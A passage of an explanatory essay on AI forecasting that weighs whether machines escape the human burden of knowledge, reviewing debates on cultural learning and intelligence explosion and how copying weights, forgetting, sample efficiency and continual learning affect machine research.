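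The best evidence for a real decline therefore comes from studies that don't use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. One analyzed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared car models or mobile phones. The list isn't an independent check, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among its coauthors and the team found most of the studies by searching for papers that cite their work or closely related work. The exceptions include fetal surgery and, after 2014, AI research, where disruption rose, as we would expect from fishing out if new fields start with plenty of easy discoveries.

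Even if the average really has declined, the decline alone wouldn't be enough to identify its cause. Wu and colleagues list studies that attribute it to larger teams, ageing scientists, the burden of knowledge, cautious peer review and the dominance of established researchers, and they consider none of these explanations definitive. One of the listed studies found that the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed about the same for six decades. Since there are now far more scientists, that would mean fewer such papers per scientist, in line with Bloom and colleagues' results, but the finding relies on the same disputed index.

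### What would be left if machines escaped the burden

Machines that could copy what their predecessors had learned would escape the burden of knowledge but not fishing out. A forecast of machine research therefore depends heavily on how much of the past decline each of these two effects caused.

Suppose that research productivity falls by 5 percent a year, close to the figure for the US economy, and that the burden and fishing out are the only causes. Removing the burden would slow the decline from now on and also recover the productivity already lost to it. The figures in the table are for a decline that has already lasted 70 years, compounded continuously.

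| Burden's share of the decline | Yearly decline without the burden | Research effort must double every | One-off gain in research productivity | Years until fishing out cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 14 years | None | 0 |
| 25% | 3.75% | 18 years | 2.4-fold | 23 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 28 years | 5.8-fold | 70 |
| 75% | 1.25% | 55 years | 14-fold | 210 |
| 100% | None | No increase needed | 33-fold | Never |

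If the burden caused a quarter of the decline, as the rough guess from team sizes suggests, machines free of it would start out 2.4 times as productive as today's researchers. At the historical pace of discovery, fishing out would reduce their productivity to today's level after 23 years. If the burden caused three-quarters of the decline, they would start out 14 times as productive and keep most of that advantage for decades. Forecasters who accept every number in Bloom and colleagues' paper could therefore still disagree about the machines' initial productivity by a factor of six, and about their later productivity by more.

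The periods in the last column would also be shorter if machines did research faster, because fishing out depends on how much people or machines have already found, not on how much time has passed. If discoveries came ten times as fast, the 23 years would shrink to little more than two.

Duplicated work and worse institutions also caused some of the decline, and machines might avoid only part of each problem. Many copies of one system could share their results and avoid repeating one another's experiments, or they could all have the same idea at once. They would have no careers to protect, but a new drug would still need months or years of patient trials and a regulator's approval. Poorly functioning markets would hold back some inventions more than others. A farmer has to be persuaded to buy a better seed, whereas an AI company can use a better training method in its next model without having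 to sell the method.

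## Judging the argument that culture, not intelligence, sets the pace

Even a machine free of the burden of knowledge would need something to learn from, because cleverness alone doesn't tell a designer how to make a chip. Some writers conclude that a clever machine would depend on other people's knowledge as heavily as engineers do, and so couldn't start an intelligence explosion by itself. Their argument runs as follows:

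1. People owe their achievements mainly to accumulated culture.
2. Individual intelligence achieves little without that culture.
3. A machine would need culture as much as people do, and could neither absorb it nor add to it much faster than they can.
4. A very intelligent machine would therefore not race ahead on its own.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, which is easy to leave out. If a machine could learn in a few months everything people know, it might quickly surpass them even if the first two premises were true.

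### Explorers, children and chimpanzees

Much of the evidence for the first two premises comes from explorers who died in places where local people lived well. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose two ships became stuck in sea ice at King William Island in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit regard the island as rich in resources. Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip and his men had good equipment, yet everyone on the expedition died. A little over 50 years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

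Newcomers had little chance of working out these skills for themselves. The central Inuit built snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, without the walls melting. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* adds that a reliable fire required a soapstone lamp, oil from blubber and a wick made from a particular species of moss. To get drinking water, people had to identify old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt, by its colour and texture.

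In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia ate cakes that the local Yandruwandha people had made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. They then refused further help and made their own by grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water, not knowing that the seeds had to be roasted first. The cakes filled their stomachs but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. The only survivor was a man who accepted more help from the Yandruwandha.

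These stories are good evidence that people depend on culture. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the explorers and the local people all had human brains, so comparing them doesn't show what a difference in intelligence would do. Amundsen's success also counts against the third premise. He learned in two winters what had taken the Inuit many generations to develop, and a machine that could learn from people would have the same shortcut.

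Experiments with children show how strongly people rely on copying. In 1993 Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, holding it tines down so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. As Levy describes the results, the chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked better, while the children tended to copy the demonstrator. In another experiment, infants who saw an adult turn on a switch with the adult's head used their own heads too, although they could have used their hands. Levy infers that copying local methods has generally served people better than working things out alone.

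Copying everything makes sense for a learner who can't tell which steps matter. A child who uses a rake badly loses a few sweets, but someone who leaves out the roasting can die. A learner who understood why the seeds needed roasting could keep that step and safely drop the useless ones. The children's behaviour may therefore reflect the limits of human understanding, and a more intelligent learner might have less need to copy so faithfully.

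### Four versions of the argument

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether any learner could keep improving itself without limit. The record of AI research was discouraging, since even the programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, appeared to work well and then stopped making progress. Individual people also have limits, because they memorise slowly, age and die. But Hall saw no upper limit on what the scientific community could learn. He reasoned that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build a community of such machines, which could improve itself indefinitely.

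A community also protects against fixed ideas. Every learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, because there are too many to consider, and a learner who favours the wrong kind can get stuck. In a community of many scientists, someone may favour the right kind, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall wondered whether a single machine might become too fixed in its thinking, even with a perfect memory and no fear of death.

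Hall concluded that a takeoff would need many machines at the level of research scientists, so it would happen more slowly than people imagined. But his own figures suggest that assembling those machines might not take long. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run it 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Once one such scientist existed, its owners could run more copies by buying more hardware, although identical copies might all get stuck on the same idea. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers instead of programmers, but programming was among the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well.

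Levy blames the fear of superintelligent machines on what he calls the Martian model, after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives through his own ingenuity. He thinks machines will need culture too, but sees nothing to stop them from acquiring it. They might improve on it, for example by simulating many variations of a practice and adopting the best. Levy therefore accepts that machines could far surpass people today, and expects a "cultural ratchet" alongside the intelligence explosion or in place of it.

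Levy is optimistic because he thinks groups reason better when their members disagree. People defend their own ideas and look for faults in other people's. This makes them poor judges individually, but in a group someone examines every idea critically. He argues that machines would benefit from human disagreement and so would have a reason to keep people alive and thinking. He concedes that machines might simulate the disagreement instead, and that nothing he says is decisive. This part of his argument is about how machines would treat people and has little bearing on how fast machines would progress.

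François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that civilisation is the system that improves itself. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. According to Chollet, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and science. Billions of people working over thousands of years may eventually produce an AI more intelligent than any one of them, but that AI, like a person, could not build a better AI by itself. It would join the rest of civilisation, which would keep improving AI at a roughly linear pace.

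In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet had already tried to explain why progress would be linear. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each used 100 points of effort on the most valuable combination of discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet argued that real science progresses steadily only because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

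He then assumed that each discovery a self-improving machine made would be worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so its progress would level off as in Chalmers's example. If the first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one is worth half as much as the last, the total can never exceed 200. A machine whose speed was proportional to that total would never work more than twice as fast as it did after its first discovery.

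The conclusion follows from assuming that the values add up to a finite total. If they fell more slowly, say to a half, a third and a quarter of the first, the total would grow without limit. Chollet accepts that the machine could accelerate for a while if enough big discoveries remained. His model is about fishing out, where the biggest discoveries get used up, rather than about culture.

The economist Robin Hanson made the fourth version of the argument in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He distinguishes an AI system's architecture (its most basic design features) from its content (the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill it contains). If systems improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

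Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks more big insights would have made little difference, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

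Engelbart's team was also human, and its tools sped up only part of its work. Yudkowsky thought an AI rewriting its own design would matter far more than researchers getting a computer mouse. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson replied that a machine able to rewrite itself might still lack the wisdom to do it usefully. He attributed the rise of farming to accumulated knowledge of plants and animals, and guessed that industry grew out of networks of specialists. He did not think a better way of thinking was the main cause of either.

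Only Chollet's version implies that machines as a group will progress no faster than civilisation already does. Hall expects a delay before the acceleration starts, Levy expects machines to need culture first, and Hanson expects many developers to share the gains. A forecaster could accept any of these last three views and still predict very fast progress.

### Whether human limits apply to other minds

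Chollet supports the second premise by pointing out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. By Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that people couldn't reach the moon. The differences among people are too small to show what a much more intelligent mind could do, and the evidence from explorers has the same weakness.

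Chollet also mentions children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language or other human behaviour. Yudkowsky compares this to vision, which doesn't develop properly in an animal that grows up in the dark. Throughout evolution, eyes received light and children had other people around, so natural selection didn't favour brains that could develop without them. The need for company in childhood therefore doesn't show how much of a person's intelligence comes from other people, and engineers might design a mind without that need.

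Yudkowsky's best counterexample to the second premise is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself. It started without human games to study and became far better than any human player. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and even the most gifted person who had to rediscover that knowledge alone would lose to a professional, but a machine could master this one game without the culture.

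However, Go suits such a learner unusually well. The rules are exact and every game has a clear result, so the program could try out strategies in millions of games. Nobody can test winter clothing or a new drug that quickly. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and reasoning in general, and points out that human civilisation also developed without a teacher. But that took thousands of years, partly because many experiments took a season or a lifetime.

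Yudkowsky also doubts that only a community can match another community. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an online forum with four strong players to guide them. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky argues that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech is slow, a problem that the parts of a single machine wouldn't have. The example weakens Hall's reason for expecting a delay, but it doesn't support the case for a machine without culture, because Kasparov had studied the same chess tradition as his opponents.

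Against the claim that progress is linear, Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly accepts that science has recently advanced at a constant pace, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single machine to have the same problem. Neither man's evidence settles the question because, as in the dispute over Bloom and colleagues' measurements, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on what counts as one unit of it. The world economy also grew partly because the population did, so its growth can't show what a fixed number of minds would achieve.

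The central question in the 2008 debate was whether a machine's discoveries would spread. Hanson observed that when early humans developed better brains, chimpanzees couldn't copy them, because species don't exchange genes. Ideas do spread from person to person, he argued, so no inventor has kept an advantage that large since. Yudkowsky thought that better designs for AI minds would be more like genes than ideas, since people couldn't install them in their own heads. Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't use them. Yudkowsky answered that AIs with different designs would store their thoughts in incompatible forms, as if each had a private language.

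They also disagreed less about speed than it seemed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect a machine to become about 10^20 times more capable within a week. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled its power would make it only a million times more capable, so it would need many more. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of improvement before the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the takeoff then lasted two years.

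### Whether culture made human progress sudden

People usually cite the importance of culture as a reason to expect slow AI progress, but it can also suggest a sudden jump. Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich developed a model called the cultural brain hypothesis to explain why humans became so different from other apes. In their simulations, individuals are born, learn on their own or from others, and move between groups, and those with more useful knowledge are more likely to survive. Larger brains hold more knowledge but need more energy to grow and maintain.

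In some of the simulations, a feedback loop begins. When a group has more worth learning, larger brains and better copying become more useful, and these in turn let the group accumulate more. The loop requires several conditions at once:

- Individuals must copy one another accurately.
- Some must discover things on their own, or there would be nothing to copy.
- The environment must be rich enough to reward extra knowledge.
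- The best-adapted individuals must not have too many more offspring than others, because this would favour those who learn alone.

This combination is rare, which may be why only one species has come so far. AI might likewise progress slowly until researchers find the right mix of individual and social learning, and very rapidly afterwards. The AI researcher Rohin Shah finds the account of human evolution reasonably convincing, but it made him only slightly more inclined to expect a sudden jump. In his view, people needed to learn from one another because larger brains need disproportionately more resources and everyone dies. Machines don't have to die, and he expects their cost to grow only in proportion to their size.

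An example shows why the resources needed for learning ability matter. Suppose there are 100 discoveries to make, each requiring one unit of learning ability, and each member of a group needs two more units to copy what the others find. A single mind needs 100 units to discover everything, while a group of 100 minds can do it with three units each. The table gives the total resources needed, counting those for one unit as 1.

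| How the cost of a mind grows | One mind makes all 100 discoveries | 100 minds make one each and copy the rest |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of its learning ability | 10,000 | 900 |
| In proportion to its learning ability | 100 | 300 |

Evolution operated under conditions roughly like those in the first row, so it favoured groups that shared knowledge. If the second row describes machines, one large learner needs fewer resources. Shah still expects AI systems to learn from people to use what people already know, but he thinks this would take them only to about the human level. The example doesn't account for time, and a hundred minds working at once might finish sooner than one.

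Paul Christiano, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives a different reason to doubt the jump. Evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so a few simple changes could have made their descendants much better at all three. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities all the time and should find such easy improvements along the way. But if the cultural brain hypothesis is right, evolution was selecting for social learning as human ancestors' brains grew, and a sudden takeoff still followed.

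The number of changes the human brain needed for culture and language also matters. According to AI Impacts, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that they came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He says he might change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

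Quintin Pope explains the human speed-up differently in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Animals learn all their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes carry information forward. Suppose a brain makes two small changes to what it knows every second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion changes, while evolution makes one change to the species. Once people began passing on knowledge through culture, some of those changes to what they knew survived. Even if only one in 10,000 did, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

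On this account, human progress sped up when people began passing on what they learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. AI developers already keep most of what they train, because they put most of their computing power into one large model rather than into millions of small models that they then delete. Pope therefore expects no similar speedup for AI. Developers did train each new model from scratch when he wrote, but each one used so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would have helped comparatively little.

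What a model works out during a task is still lost when the task ends, unless the model writes it down or a developer uses it for training. Better ways of keeping that knowledge could bring a smaller version of the gain that culture brought to people. Pope also accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems help with AI research or gather their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks researchers can study both in advance by experimenting on existing systems.

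### Machines that have read the library

Today's language models support the first premise. Most of their knowledge comes from text that people wrote, and without it they could answer few questions about chemistry or law. Hanson was right about this in the 2008 debate, when he told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, but language models have needed far more text than anyone could read.

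Hanson was wrong about how machines would get this content. He favoured Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Its owners now claim 25 million axioms, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy", but developers of language models have come much closer to human-level intelligence with that approach than anyone has with hand-written facts.

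The second premise is still true of people, but language models can't show whether it holds for machines, because all of them have learned from human culture. AlphaGo Zero shows that it fails for at least one narrow problem. The premise may hold wherever a learner can't quickly find out whether an idea works.

Half of the third premise is now clearly false, because machines can absorb written knowledge far faster than people can. Someone who read ten papers a day for forty years would read about 730 million words. Developers train large models on trillions of words, and reading just one trillion would take about 1,400 such careers. Models may still miss what nobody wrote down. For example, a model that had read only the notes of the Burke and Wills expedition would also leave out the roasting step.

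Levy argued that learning human culture from digitised books and newspapers wouldn't be enough for a machine, because the world keeps changing and knowledge goes out of date. The machine would have to keep adding to the culture. How fast it could do so, which is the other half of the third premise, seems to depend on the field.

Machines have already added to human knowledge in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, or sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture in his doctorate, judged the solution worthy of "The Book", Paul Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. The model had learned from human mathematics and then found something that people had missed.

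In mathematics, as in Go, a machine can check its work without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world. A machine developing a better seed would have to wait for the plants to grow, however much it had read. The cultural argument is therefore still a reason to expect slower progress where knowledge comes from slow experiments or where much of it is unwritten, but it is no longer a reason to expect machines to learn at a human pace.

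The argument also still counts against forecasts in which a single machine gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Models from different companies may store their knowledge in incompatible forms, as Yudkowsky expected, but they can all read the same published papers and one another's writing. A developer can keep a training method secret for a while, but to stay far ahead, its machine would have to make discoveries faster than rivals could copy them or find them independently.

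## Working out which human learning limits apply to machines

Machines can absorb written knowledge much faster than people, but slow reading is only one limit on human learning. People also start from nothing, master few subjects, forget, age and die, and their unwritten skills are often lost when they die. The table shows how far each limit applies to a language model.

| Human limit | Does a machine have it? |
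|---|---|
| Starting from nothing | Only the first copy does |
| Slow intake | No, because training covers many texts at once |
| Narrow breadth | Mostly not, though models tend to think alike |
| Forgetting | Not through disuse, but new training can overwrite old knowledge |
| Ageing | Stored weights don't decay, but what they contain goes out of date |
| Death | No, as long as someone keeps the file |
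| Loss of unwritten skill | Not once a model has the skill, but text alone may not teach it |

### What copying removes

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit in its network affects the others. Once training has set these numbers, developers can copy them like any other file. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer them in about 27 minutes, and the copy would contain everything the original had learned. A new mathematician, by contrast, needs about 23 years of education.

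In Mesoudi's simulation, discovery stopped because each generation had more to copy and only a fixed amount of effort to do it with. Copying a model's weights takes the same time however much training went into them, because further training changes their values without adding more weights. Copying also introduces no errors, so the copying loss in his equation would be zero and the ceiling would disappear. Developers lose some of this advantage when they redesign the network, because the old weights usually don't fit the new design and they have to train again. The new model can still learn from the old one's answers as well as from the original texts.

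A company can withdraw a model, but anyone who keeps the file and has suitable hardware can run it again. Future hardware might weaken this advantage. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has argued that computers could save a lot of energy by storing a model's weights in the physical properties of their components, but that the model's knowledge would then be harder to copy.

A network's stored weights don't deteriorate with age, but prolonged training can make the network worse at learning new things. Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* discusses one remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that they can learn again. Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, developed the method. Developers can also start over with a fresh network, which isn't possible with an ageing scientist's brain.

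### Reading many texts at once

During training, a model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. Thousands of chips do this for different passages at the same time, and the program combines their results to update a single set of weights. Two people can divide a pile of books, but they have to explain what they learned to each other to combine it.

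Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days. That is nearly 1.2 million words a second, which equals the combined rate of about 290,000 people reading at the average speed Brysbaert found. Running more chips in parallel raises the rate further, at least until coordinating them takes too much time.

The same training covers every subject in the texts. Models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. That number is a guess, but tests of professional work also show great breadth. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave AI agents assignments from 89 professional roles, in fields from law to chip design. More than 50 specialists wrote the tasks, and a submission had to meet every requirement on a checklist that averaged 27 items. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed the opening assignment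 in 79 percent of the tasks, with one attempt at each.

A model that knows two distant fields can also connect them without finding a colleague. In the earlier example of a hundred ideas divided between two specialists, a single model could consider every pair, including the 2,500 that neither specialist could see. It might still overlook the good ones. The Stanford physicist Qi (2026) points out in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* that physics has tens of thousands of researchers with different tastes and intuitions, while AI models give similar views on the same problem even when users prompt them to adopt different personalities. Machines may therefore avoid narrow expertise but still search a narrower range of ideas than a large human community does.

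### Forgetting what came before

People lose what they don't use, while a model with fixed weights does not. But training the model on something new can damage what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Researchers observed this in 1989 and now call it catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's article, the brain reduces the problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of cells that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually.

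*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a small language model as it learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40 percent, then fell nearly all the way back when the model moved on to biology. Another method trained the weights but used the model's previous version as a teacher to keep its answers from drifting too far. Only this method left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

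Developers can also keep the old version of a model and run it alongside the new one, so catastrophic forgetting need not destroy knowledge permanently. It still makes it harder to build one model that keeps learning.

### Sharing experience and unwritten skill

Running many copies of a model would help research less if each had to learn every lesson separately, but agents can write lessons down for others to read. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of its attempts at 97 tasks when it had no memory of earlier work. Its own saved lessons raised this to between 10 and 17 percent, depending on the method, and lessons saved by Anthropic's Sonnet raised it to 28.9 percent. Mistral Large's weights didn't change in any of these tests, so a model can benefit immediately from lessons another company's model has learned.

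Agents also share findings while they work. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes an incident during an evaluation at OpenAI in which 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board. Some became leaders because of information they had found and shared. Unlike copying weights, this requires time to write and read messages, so large groups may face a smaller version of the coordination problem that human teams have.

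Sharing also matters for skills that people rarely write down. Qi observes that a scientific paper usually leaves out the failed attempts, practical tricks and judgments that produced the result. A new student has to rebuild this know-how, often by working beside someone who has it. Human experts can't copy such a skill directly to another person, but once a model has learned it, copying the model's weights copies the skill, even if nobody can put it into words.

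The difficulty is getting the skill into the first model. Qi expects AI agents to pick up some of it by using researchers' software and instruments and seeing failed trials and unexpected readings. He also suggests that scientists might one day publish a working agent with a paper, so that readers could ask it why the researchers chose one method over another. Neither approach would capture much of a glassblower's manual skill unless a robot with suitable sensors could practise the work.

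### How many examples a machine needs

Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs few examples to learn something. People seem far more sample-efficient than language models, and the usual evidence is how many words each takes in. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to some 200 million by adulthood. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a 13-year-old has encountered between 100 million and a billion words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 10 million to 100 million by adolescence. Language models' training sets often contain between one and ten trillion words, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). Patel estimates that the leading models' training sets contain tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

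| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with a person at adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Person at adulthood (Patel) | 200 million | 1 |
| Person after 80 years at the same rate | 930 million | about 5 times |
| Model trained on 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 50,000 times |
| Model trained on 200 trillion | 200 trillion | 1 million times |

These ratios show how much more text a model receives, but not how much more it needs for each skill. From its 10 trillion words, a model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, more than any person learns. People also learn from sight, touch and conversation, which the word count leaves out. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in basic training reads whatever comes next. People also start with brains that evolution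 has shaped for learning.

A fairer test gives both learners a similar amount of language. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard.

Frank pictures each word as a bucket that gains a drop whenever the child hears it, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. If the drops stayed the same size, the odds that a child says a particular word would rise in proportion to age. In his data, the odds rose in proportion to age raised to a power between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at the lower power, the odds nearly triple between 20 and 22 months, while drops of constant size would raise them by a tenth. A toddler may hear "book" thousands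 of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

The language models showed no such acceleration. Their exponents clustered around 1, so they learned no more from each additional word than from earlier ones. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because they use the words they know to work out new ones. The parents' reports may also partly reflect children getting better at speaking. His models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Much larger models can use a new word after one explanation in a prompt, but they need vastly more language than a child to acquire that ability.

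Physical and local skills show the gap more clearly than vocabulary does. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether dots on microscope slides are macrophages, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but a human employee learns hundreds of such small skills without anyone building a training program for each. Poor sample efficiency therefore matters most where examples are rare or every workplace is different, and less in programming or mathematics, where developers can supply millions of exercises and every copy of the model has the resulting skills.

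### A lifetime of computation

The gap is smaller when measured in computation than in words. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft forecast of when AI might transform the economy, based partly on comparisons with biology. One of these, the lifetime anchor, assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 operations. If machines learned as efficiently as brains, a training run of that size might produce a machine as capable as an adult.

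Developers have since gone well past that figure. Large training runs now use close to 10^26 operations, about as much computation as a hundred human lifetimes, although Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer. Models trained with that much computation do many things no adult can do, but they still can't pick up a new job from a few examples as an adult can, so matching the brain's total computation was evidently not enough to reproduce the way people learn.

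The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. At 10^17 operations a second, a lifetime would involve as much computation as the largest of these training runs. The anchor also leaves out evolution's computation, which Cotra separately estimated at about 10^41 operations. A forecaster's answer can therefore change enormously depending on how much of their ability they think a person inherited.

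People may need fewer words than models partly because their brains do more computation per word. A person whose brain performs 10^24 operations while taking in 200 million words uses 5 × 10^15 operations per word. A model that trains on 10 trillion words with 10^26 operations uses 10^13 per word, or 500 times fewer. Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, so the true difference may be much smaller. Developers who run short of text could still use more computation on each example, for instance by having a model work through exercises based on it.

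Copying also spreads the computation used in training across all the copies. If 10,000 copies of the model go to work, each one's share is 10^22 operations, or a hundredth of the computation in a human lifetime. Inefficient learning takes a lot of computation only once, because the copies don't have to be trained again.

### Learning after release

A person learns from each day's work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Praising or correcting the model in a conversation doesn't change those weights. Freezing the weights helps with safety, because a model that kept learning would no longer be quite the one its developers had tested.

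The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports an analysis by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. They note that a toddler moves easily between the two. In AI, engineers decide when to switch, what data to collect and when to retrain. The researchers propose a control system that would make these decisions itself.

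For now, agents mostly learn on the job by keeping notes. Software around the model saves lessons in text files and inserts the relevant ones into later prompts. This works imperfectly. Pathways AI complained in August 2026 that Claude's memory could bring up a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large could still solve 88 percent of the tasks it had previously mastered when it used one note-taking method, but only 65 percent when it used the method that taught it more.

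*Continual Learning Exam* tested this approach on longer jobs in October 2026. Each of its 120 tasks had five assignments that built on one another. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a processor design and later uses the results to diagnose a faulty counter. Opus 5 did best, but even with feedback and a second attempt it passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median system passed the first assignment in 62.5 percent of tasks and all five in 8.3 percent.

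That steep fall doesn't prove that agents failed to learn. A system with a constant 62.5 percent chance of passing each assignment would pass five in a row only 9.5 percent of the time, and the later assignments had longer checklists. The exam also had no comparison group whose notes were erased between tasks, so it can't show how much the notes helped. It shows that the best systems tested were still unreliable over a long sequence of professional work, though stronger models have come out since.

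Some developers update the weights instead. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues let an agent train on its own experience during use, replaying stored episodes to learn more from each. In their one test, this training carried over better to new situations and caused less forgetting than putting the same experience into the prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested whether a model could replace facts that had changed while keeping the rest, using monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The methods that best protected old knowledge struggled to correct it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, coped better with changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

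Narrow systems already benefit from lasting learning. Feuerriegel (*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, 2026) used five years of data from Bosch to train models that predict when machines need maintenance. The models had to learn about new products without forgetting any of the 25 configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with other methods. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a more cautious cycle for robots: developers record successes, failures and human interventions, update the model offline, and release it only after testing both its old and new skills.

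Researchers disagree about how long general models will lack this ability. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting changes to the weights may be closer than people assume, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But every system in *Continual Learning Exam* still had fixed weights in October, so public evidence had not yet confirmed Douglas's prediction.

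In 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem. By June 2026, in *the next paradigm*, he thought models might not need to change their weights if they could hold a new employee's first six months of experience in context. Six months is about a thousand working hours, which at 2,000 words an hour comes to about two million words, plus everything the employee saw and did. A model that can accept all that material as input may still not use it well.

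Even when a model's weights are frozen, developers can preserve a lesson by including it in the next round of training. That takes weeks or months, whereas an apprentice may learn from a mistake the same day. The delay slows each cycle of improvement, but every copy of the new model then has the lesson, while the apprentice's colleagues still have to learn it for themselves.

### Whether data limits every learner

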